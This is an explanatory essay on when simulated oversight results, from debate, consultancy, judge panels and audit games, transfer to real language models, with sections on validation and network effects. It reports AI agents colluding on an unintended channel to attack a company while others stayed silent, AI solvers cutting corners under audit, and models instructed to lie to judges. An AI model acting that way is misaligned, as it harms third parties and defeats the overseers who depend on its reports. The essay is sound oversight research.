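# When results from simulated agent populations transfer to oversight protocols with real models

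## What a simulated oversight result is, and what it means for it to transfer

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker or busier overseer checks the work of more capable AI systems. Researchers often study these procedures in simulation before trying them on real systems. They write a program in which simple artificial agents argue, judge, cheat or report one another according to rules, run it many times, and count how often the overseer is right. The count is exact and easy to get, but it describes the artificial agents. The simulation alone cannot show whether the result also holds when language models do the arguing and people or other models do the judging.

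### The overseer's problem and four protocols

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. It borrows the example of a group of people with no medical training who must get sound medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed far more research than any one clinician, but also a good deal of outdated or false information, and nobody in the group can tell which is which.

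Sometimes the overseer has the skill but not the time. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, running on OpenAI models and meant to stay isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unintended message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents on the board could see the planning, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

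*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a protocol in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One side says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. The term "debate" also refers to a technique in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote to improve their own answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes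 this from debate before a judge, and only the judged kind is an oversight protocol.

In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it before deciding. Experimenters typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has this structure too, since a person usually decides whether to accept one model's answer.

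A judge panel replaces the single judge with several, who vote separately or after talking to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used panels of three to seven judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Audit allocation is the division of a limited number of checks among agents or tasks. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a US benefits programme open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot verify every claim, so it must choose which kinds of claim to check and how often. With AI systems, the equivalent of a claim is a piece of an agent's work, or the agent's silence about another agent's work.

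### Who stands in for the real agents

The simplest substitute is a scripted agent, whose behaviour is a rule or a probability that the researcher writes down. Scripted agents are traditionally used in agent-based models, which are simulations in which many individually specified agents interact and the researcher observes the collective result. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a trader that buys some of a resource if the price is right and its own stock has reached some threshold. This is a behavioural rule, an assumption about how an agent chooses what to do.

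Theorists prefer to model players as perfect optimisers, which always play the best available move. Irving and colleagues showed that when such players debate, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checking can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. The same judge checking a single agent's answers can settle only questions in the smaller class NP. Current theory still assumes ideal players. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees for players who follow dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does.

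Assuming perfect optimisation can lead to conclusions that look odd for a real agent. Suppose an AI system gains *g* by cutting a corner and loses *F* if an audit catches it. It is indifferent between cutting the corner and not when the audit probability is *g/F*, and in equilibrium the auditor checks at that rate. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the audit rate but leaves the rate of corner-cutting unchanged, because that rate depends only on the auditor's own costs and gains. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives this "paradox of penalties" for a game between an AI solver and its auditor. The paradox would not arise with a scripted agent that cuts corners one time in ten regardless of the penalty.

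Small trained learners fall between the two. Casheekar and Tangirala trained small neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to report unsafe tasks or stay silent about them. An optimiser switches to reporting as soon as reporting earns the most reward, but a learner that has settled into silence may stay silent, because training moves it only toward nearby behaviour that earns slightly more. The judge can also be a small learner. In the one experiment Irving and colleagues ran, agents argued over images of handwritten digits before a classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

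All of these agents are deliberately simplified. Although language models look like the real models under oversight, researchers also use them as stand-ins in two ways.

One way to simulate misaligned behaviour is to tell a model to act it out. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had models argue for opposite answers, so in every debate one model defended a false answer because it was told to. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say that results from such experiments hold only to the extent that current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. There is some reason to doubt that they can, since Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained for honesty, which may have made them poor at lying.

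The other is to replace the human judge with a weaker model, as Kenton and colleagues also did, to save money and iterate faster. The concern here is whether the model makes the mistakes a person would make. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge and found that debate helped the people but gave the weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

### Why use stand-ins at all

The most obvious reason to use scripted agents is cost. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from language models. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls. A scripted agent costs almost nothing to run, and if the script is simple enough, a formula can replace the simulation.

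Scoring an overseer requires knowing the correct answer, but oversight matters most on questions nobody can answer yet. Bowman and colleagues address this with a design called sandwiching, based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. They choose tasks on which the model beats ordinary participants but not experts, have the participants supervise the model without expert help, and bring in the experts only at the end to judge the outcome. Their own experiment used exam questions with known answers instead of experts. In a scripted simulation, the researcher decides what is true, so the correct answer is always known.

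The last reason, and the hardest to get around, is that the models a protocol must eventually oversee don't exist yet. When Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022, no system broadly exceeded human abilities. Models have improved enormously since, but an overseer choosing a protocol today still has to worry about the next model, and can't obtain a deliberately deceptive one for testing. A researcher can write a deceptive simulated agent in an afternoon, but it will deceive only in ways the researcher thought of.

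### Three rounds and a majority

A small example shows how much of a result such an agent can determine in advance. A researcher simulates a three-round debate with a scripted judge. In each round, the judge sides with the honest debater with probability *p* = 0.7, independently of the other rounds, and whoever takes at least two rounds wins. The honest debater wins all three with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so the total probability of winning the debate is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 78.4%. The probability of winning a single-round debate is 70%, so the researcher concludes that more rounds help.

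When *p* is 0.45, the same formula gives 42.5%, so three rounds are worse than one. Going from one round to three changes the result by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. Adding more rounds makes the gain or loss larger. With five rounds, the earlier figure rises to 83.7% and this one falls to 40.7%.

The rounds might also not be independent, even if *p* is still 0.7. If whatever fools the judge in the first round fools it again in every later round, all the rounds agree, the majority verdict is the same as the first, and accuracy stays at 70% however long the debate runs.

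The simulation did not model arguments. Its conclusion follows from two assumptions about the judge, that it leans toward the truth and that its mistakes are unrelated. More runs would estimate the 78.4% more precisely but would not test either assumption. Real debates may also lack the round-by-round verdicts that the simulation adds up. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges read the whole transcript and answered once, and cutting three rounds to one made no significant difference.

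### Transfer belongs to a conclusion and a target

A simulation's conclusion transfers when it also holds for the target system, which is a particular set of real models and overseers with their tasks and incentives. The same conclusion can transfer to one target system and not to another. For example, "more rounds help" might transfer to specialists who are right more often than not and look at each round afresh, but it would fail for hurried annotators on a subject where most people share the same misconception. Transfer therefore has to be judged for each conclusion and target system, not by whether the simulation is realistic in general.

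Casheekar and Tangirala put one network in control of a whole team that had learned to stay silent. They counted a run as a recovery if the team then let through under 1% of unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of legitimate ones. With the same audit budget, none of the 48 runs recovered when the agents drew their actions independently, but all 48 did when the agents acted on a single shared draw. The shared draw also changed how the training algorithm explored, so the incentives may not explain all of the difference. Someone who runs many copies of one model can't tell which result applies without knowing whether the copies decide separately.

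### Five things that may transfer

One simulation usually supports several conclusions, and they do not stand or fall together.

A **level**, such as 78.4% accuracy or a gain of 8.4 points, needs the strongest conditions to transfer. A **direction**, such as more rounds helping or larger penalties reducing cheating, can transfer under weaker ones. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) explains this difference with a framework from Falk and Heckman, in which an outcome is a function of all its causes, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ). For the size of *X*₁'s effect to carry over to a new setting, its contribution must be linear and separable from that of the other causes. For an absolute accuracy to carry over, the other causes must also add up to the same amount in both settings. For the direction to carry over, *Y* need only move one way as *X*₁ rises, and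 the differences between the settings must not reverse it. Kessler and Vesterlund expect, for instance, that more bidders in an auction will raise the seller's revenue whether the bidders are students or oil executives, though by different amounts.

The weaker condition can still fail. In the three-round example, *X*₁ is the number of rounds, *p* is one of the other causes, and lowering *p* from 0.7 to 0.45 reverses the effect of *X*₁.

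A **ranking** of protocols combines the directions of all the pairwise comparisons between them. Four protocols make six comparisons, and one reversal at the top changes which protocol someone should use. Rankings also depend on the metric. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge believes it. The model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so with a weak judge OpenTrust would beat any real protocol on accuracy, even though it provides no oversight. They prefer to measure how much better an agent scores by arguing for the correct answer than for an incorrect one. OpenTrust scores zero on that measure because the judge believes the agent in both cases.

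A **threshold** is a value at which behaviour changes in kind. In the game of Casheekar and Tangirala, suppose every task has *k* witnesses, the tasks are worth *B* in total to the team, and silence carries a total expected cost *D*. If *D* lies between *B* and *kB*, reporting pays best, yet a team whose agents share one probability of silence learns to report only if that probability starts below

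(*D*/*kB*)^(1/(*k* − 1)).

With *B* = 1, *D* = 1.5 and *k* = 4, the threshold is about 0.72, and a team that starts above it gradually becomes completely silent. Increasing *D* to 3 raises the threshold to 0.91.

Whether a threshold exists and where it lies are separate questions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models settled on a shared name for something and were then joined by agents that always used a different one. Theoretical models put the minority needed to flip the group at 10% to 40%, and experiments with people support 25%. Among the language models, it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and on which name the group already held, and populations of one model abandoned the weaker name without any such agents present. Tipping points appeared roughly as theory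 predicted, but a plan that assumed a 25% threshold would have been badly wrong.

Finally, the **mechanism** is the process that produces the result. Zhao and colleagues insist that reproducing a pattern does not show that the simulation produced it the way the world does. They quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of multiplying with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales, which gives right answers by a method most people don't use. The naming experiments led to a similar dispute. Critics said that the models' behaviour was indistinguishable from data leakage, the recall of material from training, and that repeating a successful name was trivial. The experimenters answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that triviality could not explain the tipping points or the group-level biases that appeared even when individual agents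 had none.

The mechanism matters most when someone wants to change the protocol. Zhao and colleagues accept a model that only predicts well if its predictions can be checked against observed outcomes, but for an untried intervention the model has to get the causes right. Suppose real judges in a three-round debate are 78.4% accurate, exactly as in the simulation. They might be combining three independent impressions, or they might be deciding after the opening statements and ignoring the rest. Moving to five rounds would raise their accuracy to 83.7% if they combine impressions, but would take more time without changing their accuracy if they decide after the opening statements.

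## Stating the claim and checking the simulation itself

Checking a simulation requires knowing what the researcher wants it to show, because different claims need different evidence. For example, "more rounds help" could be a prediction about the judges a company will hire next month, an explanation of results the company already has, or a mathematical claim about majority votes.

### Four jobs a simulation can do

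A **prediction** states something the modeller doesn't yet know, accurately enough to be useful. How the simulation produces the number matters little, but the modeller has to commit to the number before seeing the result.

An **explanation** starts from a known result and shows one chain of causes that could have produced it. The researcher builds the mechanisms in that chain into the simulation. If real judges don't behave like the scripted ones, the simulation attributes the real judges' results to mechanisms that didn't produce them.

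**Theoretical exploration** works out what follows from a set of assumptions, much as a proof does. One example is the finding that extra rounds help when the judge is right more often than not and treats each round independently. This finding holds whether or not such a judge exists, so it isn't evidence about real judges.

An **illustration** is a single worked case that makes an idea clear or shows that something can happen.

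Most simulations of oversight protocols with scripted agents begin as exploration or illustration. Trouble starts when someone choosing a protocol reads them as predictions.

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their goal. In her example, a storm surge model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure in a climate like today's, can nearly always tell whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. Adequacy therefore depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, and not only on how accurately the model represents the sea.

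One of the failures Parker lists is a simplification that amplifies errors in the model's input data. A majority vote over three rounds does this when the judge's chance *p* of getting a round right is near one half. An error of two percentage points in the estimate of *p* then becomes an error of about three points in the accuracy of the debate. A small error in this range can also change the conclusion about whether more rounds help.

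Parker rejects the idea that a good fit to data confirms a model in general. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. Someone who thinks the data have confirmed the model may also trust results that the data never tested. For example, a simulation that reproduces the accuracy of three-round debates about short stories might be useless for ten-round debates about code.

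Sometimes the way a model is built rules out using it to answer a particular question. Parker's example is a climate model whose ocean has no internal dynamics. That model can't show how those dynamics will change as the planet warms. Similarly, a debate simulation that contains no arguments can't show whether stronger debaters will find more persuasive lies.

The best evidence that a model is adequate comes from trying it on a sample of its actual uses, but this is often impossible. For example, a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor has to be tested before any leak happens. Scientists can test it on other materials in other places, but the more those places differ from the reactor site, the weaker the support. Anyone planning to oversee next year's AI systems has the same problem, because those systems can't be tested yet. Parker adds that the assessment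 should be more careful when wrongly accepting a model would do serious harm.

### What a very simple model can show

Scripted agents can be useful even though they are unrealistic. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, households move when too few of their neighbours are like them. Even if every household is content to be in the minority, the simulated city can become sharply segregated. The model showed that mild preferences could be enough to produce a pattern that an observer might have taken as proof of strong prejudice.

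Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe models like Schelling's as thought experiments, which are useful because they are simple enough for readers to see what produces the result. More realistic households would make the cause harder to see.

The defence is limited because the model doesn't show what segregated any actual city. Larooij and Törnberg point out that it leaves out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. They also note that a simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary.

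Similarly, the silence of Casheekar and Tangirala's trained agents shows that agents may not learn to report even when reporting earns the highest reward, but it doesn't explain why the agents in the July 2026 incident stayed silent.

Simulated failures and successes differ as evidence because one example is enough to show that something can happen. Suppose someone claims that random audits always stop agents from cheating when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. One simulated population that keeps cheating under those conditions refutes the claim, but a thousand that stop don't prove it, because the next one might keep cheating.

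Many successes give some statistical assurance. If a researcher draws 300 settings at random from some range and the protocol works in all of them, then with 95% confidence it fails in no more than about 1% of that range. This bound does not apply to settings outside the range. It is also less reassuring when the agents are trying to beat the protocol, since a capable adversary will look for the settings where it fails.

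Simulated failures also need careful interpretation, because they could be due to a bug or to an assumption the researcher never meant to make. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) discusses the Duhem-Quine thesis, according to which nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation from its background assumptions. Even a genuine failure shows only that the protocol fails for agents like the simulated ones. Anyone who still wants to use the protocol should be able to say how the real agents differ and why the difference would prevent the failure.

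### Checks that need only the program

Collins, Koehler and Lynch (2024) write in *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models* that there is no universally accepted way to assess a simulation. A common distinction, though, is between verification, which checks that the program does what its description says, and validation, which checks that the model represents its target well enough for the stated purpose. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) describes this as the difference between "building the model right" and "building the right model".

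The scripted three-round debate, with *p* = 0.7 and independent rounds, is a convenient test case. The researcher claims that more rounds make the verdict more accurate.

The first step is **a full description** of the simulation. Agent-based modellers often use a template called ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"), which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. It starts with the model's purpose, then covers the agents and their variables, the order of events, the role of chance, the starting values and the detailed rules. For the debate, the researcher would have to write down who speaks first, whether the rounds are independent and what happens in a tie.

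**Verification** then compares the program with the description. Two easy tests are that a judge with *p* = 0.5 should be right half the time and a judge with *p* = 1 should always be right. A program that accidentally restarts its random-number generator at the beginning of every round would pass both. Each round would repeat the first, so the accuracy of the debate would be *p*, however many rounds there are. The researcher can catch this error by setting *p* to 0.7 and comparing the result with the 78.4% that the formula gives. In 10,000 simulated debates, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than 0.8 points, so a result near 70% means something is wrong.

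Without that comparison, the researcher might have reported that extra rounds make no difference. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers who tried to replicate others' agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some published findings turned out to be the results of software bugs. The risk remains when a language model writes the program. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* recommends treating such code as a first draft that needs thorough review and testing.

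Independent re-implementation catches errors that the original programmer can't see. Someone else rewrites the program from its description alone, and the two compare results. Robert Axtell and colleagues described this practice, called docking, in 1996. They distinguished three degrees of agreement: identical numbers, the same statistical distribution of results, and only the same relationships between variables. Agreement on relationships is enough for a claim about direction, but a claim about a level requires at least the same distribution.

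Suppose the description of a simulated debate doesn't say how to break ties. One programmer awards them to whoever spoke first, which is always the honest debater, and another tosses a coin. Their programs give identical results for three-round debates, where ties can't occur. But 42% of two-round debates are tied, and accuracy on these debates is 91% in the first program and 70% in the second, so the first programmer would conclude that two rounds are better than three.

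In *Empirical Validation Issues for Agent-Based Computational Economics*, Tesfatsion raises the related concern that a finding may come from the software or hardware used to run a model rather than from anything the model represents. Writing the second program in a different language or framework helps rule this out.

**Sensitivity analysis** varies the assumptions to see when the conclusion changes. Besides varying *p*, the researcher could allow for judges who stop listening. Say that in a share *s* of debates, the judge decides in the first round and never reconsiders. The accuracy of a three-round debate becomes

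*sp* + (1 − *s*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *p* = 0.7, going from one round to three now adds 8.4(1 − *s*) points. The gain shrinks as *s* rises, but it doesn't turn into a loss. The researcher therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of *s* to claim a particular gain. The claim that more rounds help depends on whether *p* is above one half, and hardly at all on the size of *s*.

A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions that the researcher thought to vary. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values for each parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and six give a million.

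The debate simulation can pass all of these checks before anyone has run a language model or asked a person to judge a debate. The researcher then knows that the program works, that someone else can reproduce it, and which of the tested assumptions the conclusion depends on, but not whether real judges satisfy those assumptions.

### Checks that need real judges

Tesfatsion separates four kinds of validation:

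- **Input validation** asks whether the starting conditions and parameter values are realistic. For the debate, this means measuring how often real judges side with the honest debater after one round.
- **Process validation** asks whether the steps in the model resemble what happens in the world. Real judges may not add up rounds at all, and Kenton and colleagues asked theirs for only one verdict.
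- **Descriptive output validation** compares the model's results with the data used to build it.
- **Predictive output validation** compares them with data that the researcher held back or collected later.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose a company tests real judges and finds that they are right 70% of the time after one round and 76% after three. The original simulation predicted 78.4% after three, so the researcher adjusts it. With *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 2/7, the adjusted simulation gives exactly 70% and 76%.

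This is calibration, the use of data to set a model's parameters. It doesn't test the simulation, because the researcher had two parameters to adjust and two numbers to match, and could have matched many other pairs just as well. A test would be to run five-round debates and compare their accuracy with the 79.8% that the calibrated simulation predicts.

Modellers don't all work in this order. Windrum and colleagues compare three approaches, two of which set the parameters first and then validate the model. The third, indirect calibration, first checks the model's output against broad empirical facts and then calibrates. Either way, data used to choose the parameters can't independently test them.

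Even when a model fits the data well, we may not know which mechanism produced them. Windrum and colleagues call this the identification problem. Different models can be consistent with the same data, and no statistical method can choose between models that imply the same observations. For example, the company's judges might consider every round afresh but find some questions harder than others. If *p* is 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, where the false answer is the more convincing one, accuracy is also 70% after one round and 76% after three.

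| Rounds | Some judges decide early | Some questions mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 79.8% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 85.8% | 80.3% |
| No limit | approaches 91.4% | approaches 75.0% |

Accuracy keeps rising with debate length if some judges decide early, but if some questions are misleading, it peaks at eleven rounds and then declines, because a long debate makes the judge almost certain to get those questions wrong. The average *p* is still 0.7, but this decline would never show up in a sensitivity analysis that gave every question the same *p*.

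Running five-round debates would do little to show which account is right. The two accounts differ by only 1.2 points at that length, and the standard error would be about 1.8 points with 507 decisions, the number Carro and colleagues collected from people.

A better approach is to measure how often all three rounds of a three-round debate go the same way. This should happen 55% of the time if some judges decide early and 46% of the time if some questions mislead. That nine-point difference would show up clearly in 507 debates, provided that asking judges for a verdict after every round doesn't change how they judge.

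Pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and others developed in ecology, checks whether a model reproduces several patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as individual behaviour and the overall outcome. Using several patterns makes the test stricter, because far fewer wrong models can match four or five patterns than can match one.

Identifying the mechanism may not be necessary. Windrum and colleagues, crediting an anonymous referee, suggest a more practical standard, under which validation succeeds if every model still consistent with the data leads to the same answer to the policy question. Both accounts of the judges imply that the company should move from three rounds to five. They differ on whether it should make debates as long as it can afford, so that decision has to wait for more data. Even the first conclusion depends on which rival models are considered. A third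 account, in which judges make up their minds after the third round, would also fit the data, and it would imply that the extra rounds are a waste of time.

### How studies with language-model agents check themselves

Simulations still need validation when language models replace scripted agents, even though the agents can now argue, remember and change their minds. Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers check the results of such simulations. They searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies in which several interacting language-model agents simulated human social behaviour.

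Of the 35 studies, 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, and 22 used it as their main method. Usually, the researchers, paid raters or another language model judged whether the behaviour looked believable, or the researchers argued that it resembled a well-known social pattern. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models.

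They judged the studies by three minimal standards. The validation should address the mechanism or outcome the model is about, it should use human data or experimental benchmarks agreed in advance, and the results should hold over multiple runs. Even studies with objective data often failed the first standard. For example, some researchers simulated social media to study the effects of algorithms but checked whether the posts had a realistic style. The equivalent mistake in oversight research would be to show that simulated debates read like real ones when the claim is about how often the judge is fooled.

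Most of the studies also relied on a single run, although language models can give different answers to the same prompt. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), states that none of the 35 studies carried out the sensitivity analysis needed to assess reliability.

Believability is a poor guide to whether simulated agents behave like people. When researchers made more rigorous comparisons, they often found clear differences between the two. One of the reviewed studies reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where early votes on a comment influence later ones, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among humans. The models' training data may also include published accounts of the pattern they are supposed to reproduce, in which case a match shows only that they memorised the literature. *LLM-Based Social Simulations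 Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity as another concern.

These counts come from a single coder, and the field may have improved in the more than a year and a half since the search. The review also left out studies that focused on completing tasks, so it doesn't measure the quality of oversight research. Some of its criticisms apply less to that research. Whether a language model behaves like a person matters when it plays a human judge, but not when it plays a debater, because the debater stands in for another language model. Running a simulation only once is a problem in either case.

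Cost explains some of the neglect. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation with 100 agents, each of which has ten short interactions in each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Varying two parameters over ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with the better one. (They give half a million for the latter, but their own prices don't add up to that.)

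The scripted debate could finish the same 1,000 runs in seconds on a laptop, so a researcher can use it to find the settings where the conclusion changes, then pay for language model runs at those settings.

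## Finding the behavioural rule the conclusion depends on

Sensitivity analysis usually changes the numbers in a simulation but not the behavioural rules. A conclusion can hold under every change of numbers and still depend on one rule that real agents don't follow. This happened in two well-studied lines of research on groups. In each, simulations supported one conclusion for years before anyone tested the same kind of set-up with people on a large scale.

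Both lines of research are about how the network connecting a group's members affects what the group achieves. Designers of judge panels and agent teams face a similar question when they decide how much each member sees of what the others are doing.

### Fast networks and slow ones

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups looking for good solutions to a complex problem. In simulations like theirs, a solution is a string of digits, and how much each digit adds to the payoff depends on some of the others. An agent that changes one digit at a time and keeps only improvements gets stuck when no single change helps, even if a much better solution exists. Lazer and Friedman's agents could also copy the best solution among their neighbours in the network if it was better than their own.

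A fully connected network did worse in the long run than a lattice, in which each agent saw only its neighbours. The fully connected network is efficient, meaning that information takes few steps to get from one agent to another, so a fairly good solution reached everyone quickly. Everyone adopted it, and the group stopped exploring the rest of the landscape. In the lattice, different parts of the group worked on different solutions for longer, which made it more likely that one of them would lead to a high peak.

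Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested this idea in 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. In each of 15 rounds, every player picked a point on a map, learned its payoff, and saw what three neighbours had picked and earned. Everyone had three neighbours in all eight networks, but the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps, depending on the network. The groups with shorter distances earned more, even on a payoff landscape that should have favoured longer distances.

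He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed 232 of these games in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*. A group's mean payoff was 4.65 points lower for each extra step of average distance, a difference of almost 8 points between the two extreme networks. The *p*-value is 0.010 if every game counts as a separate observation, but 0.082 if the games are averaged into one figure per network, which is the level at which distance varies. The people probably did do better on efficient networks, but the evidence comes from only eight networks.

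The experiment also used a map instead of strings of digits, stopped after 15 rounds, and scored total earnings instead of the group's eventual performance. Any of these differences from the simulation might have caused the disagreement.

### How the agents copy

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) got both results from one simulation by changing how agents copied. They simulated 100 agents on ten networks, including the eight that Mason and Watts had used. Each agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either the solution with the highest payoff or the most common one, depending on the version. In both versions, the agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its own, and otherwise went back to changing one digit at a time.

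Barkoczi and Galesic found that inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common one. They found the same reversal when they replaced the strings of digits with Mason and Watts's type of landscape, so the kind of problem doesn't explain the dispute.

Each rule needs a different network because the rules make groups converge at different speeds. A group that copies the best solution already converges quickly, so an efficient network makes it converge too soon. A group that copies the most common solution converges slowly because new discoveries start out rare, and an efficient network helps them spread.

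Mason and Watts's players may have followed something like the second rule, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared. Barkoczi and Galesic treat this as only suggestive because nobody knows exactly which strategies the players used.

If the simulation's conclusion depends on agents copying the best solution, it should hold again when people behave like those agents. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with statistical training for 16 data-science competitions, arranged in eight pairs. Participants chose which variables to put in a predictive model. One pair of competitions offered 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or adopt someone else's model. In each pair, members of one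 group saw the four best models in their whole group, while members of the other saw only the models of their four neighbours on a ring.

The ring group did better than the fully connected group in all eight pairs, and its best model was on average 20% better. (Eight wins out of eight give *p* = 0.008, the smallest value the test can produce with eight pairs.) Four of the ring groups found the best possible model, and none of the fully connected groups did. The process also matched Lazer and Friedman's account. In the first round, 64% of the members of the fully connected groups copied the best available model, which put their average 69% ahead of the ring groups. After that they had little variety left. Members of the ring groups explored from more varied starting points, though no more often, and found 36% more distinct models.

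This behaviour was largely due to the interface, which restored a participant's old model when a new one turned out worse and showed who was ahead on a leader board. The competitions therefore show that Lazer and Friedman's conclusion holds for people whose behaviour fits its assumptions, but not that people behave that way without such an interface. However, the designer of an oversight protocol often controls the interface too, and may be able to enforce a rule instead of relying on the judges to follow it.

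Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, propose a different explanation for the dispute. Their simulated agents have different skills, so each can see different improvements to the same solution. Agents that copy adopt their best neighbour's solution, while agents that collaborate keep their own and learn which improvements their neighbours can see to it. A group connected in a line beat a fully connected one when the agents only copied, but lost to it when they only collaborated. On hard problems, the best solution found by agents that only copied was worse than the best found by agents that never communicated.

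So two quite different rules reproduce the result with people, and at least one more does too. He and colleagues simulated agents that fit a statistical model of the map to every point they and their neighbours have tried, then use it to choose the next point. These agents also earned more on efficient networks. Together, the simulations show that Lazer and Friedman's conclusion depends on agents copying the best solution, but they can't show which rule Mason and Watts's players followed instead.

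### Where language models start

He and colleagues also gave the task to language models, and found that the result depended on how the agents chose their first move, a rule that is easy to overlook. Each group had 16 agents running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, on the same eight networks. With the default prompt, the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. All 16 members of a group therefore learned the payoff of the same point and had no new information to share. Network structure made no detectable difference to these groups.

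He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first prompt, telling each agent to choose its first point at random. The mean payoff rose by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Groups on more efficient networks now earned significantly more, as the human participants had.

The jump in payoffs is well established, but the change in the network effect is less certain. The loss per extra step was 0.41 points without the sentence and 1.37 with it. The standard errors were 0.82 and 0.46, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance if the two sets of games were separate samples.

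The models copied more than people did, choosing a point close to a neighbour's previous one 77% of the time with the default prompt and 86% with the added sentence, compared with 54% for people. Models that copied more did not reliably earn more. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.25 with the default prompt, compared with 0.69 for people. He et al. interpret this as the models copying their neighbours' positions without much regard for how well those neighbours are doing. If so, neither Lazer and Friedman's agents nor Mason and Watts's players would be a good substitute for these models.

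### Cooperation between neighbours

The second dispute concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a lattice who copied their most successful neighbour. Cooperation survived because cooperators formed clusters and earned enough from one another to withstand the surrounding defectors. Researchers call this effect network reciprocity. Hundreds of papers followed and often reached conflicting conclusions about which networks help cooperation, but most kept the assumption that players compare payoffs.

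People don't seem to play that way. In a 2010 lattice experiment, Jelena Grujić and colleagues found some players who mostly defected, a few who mostly cooperated, and many "moody conditional cooperators". The moody players responded to their own previous move and to how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round, but not to what the neighbours had earned.

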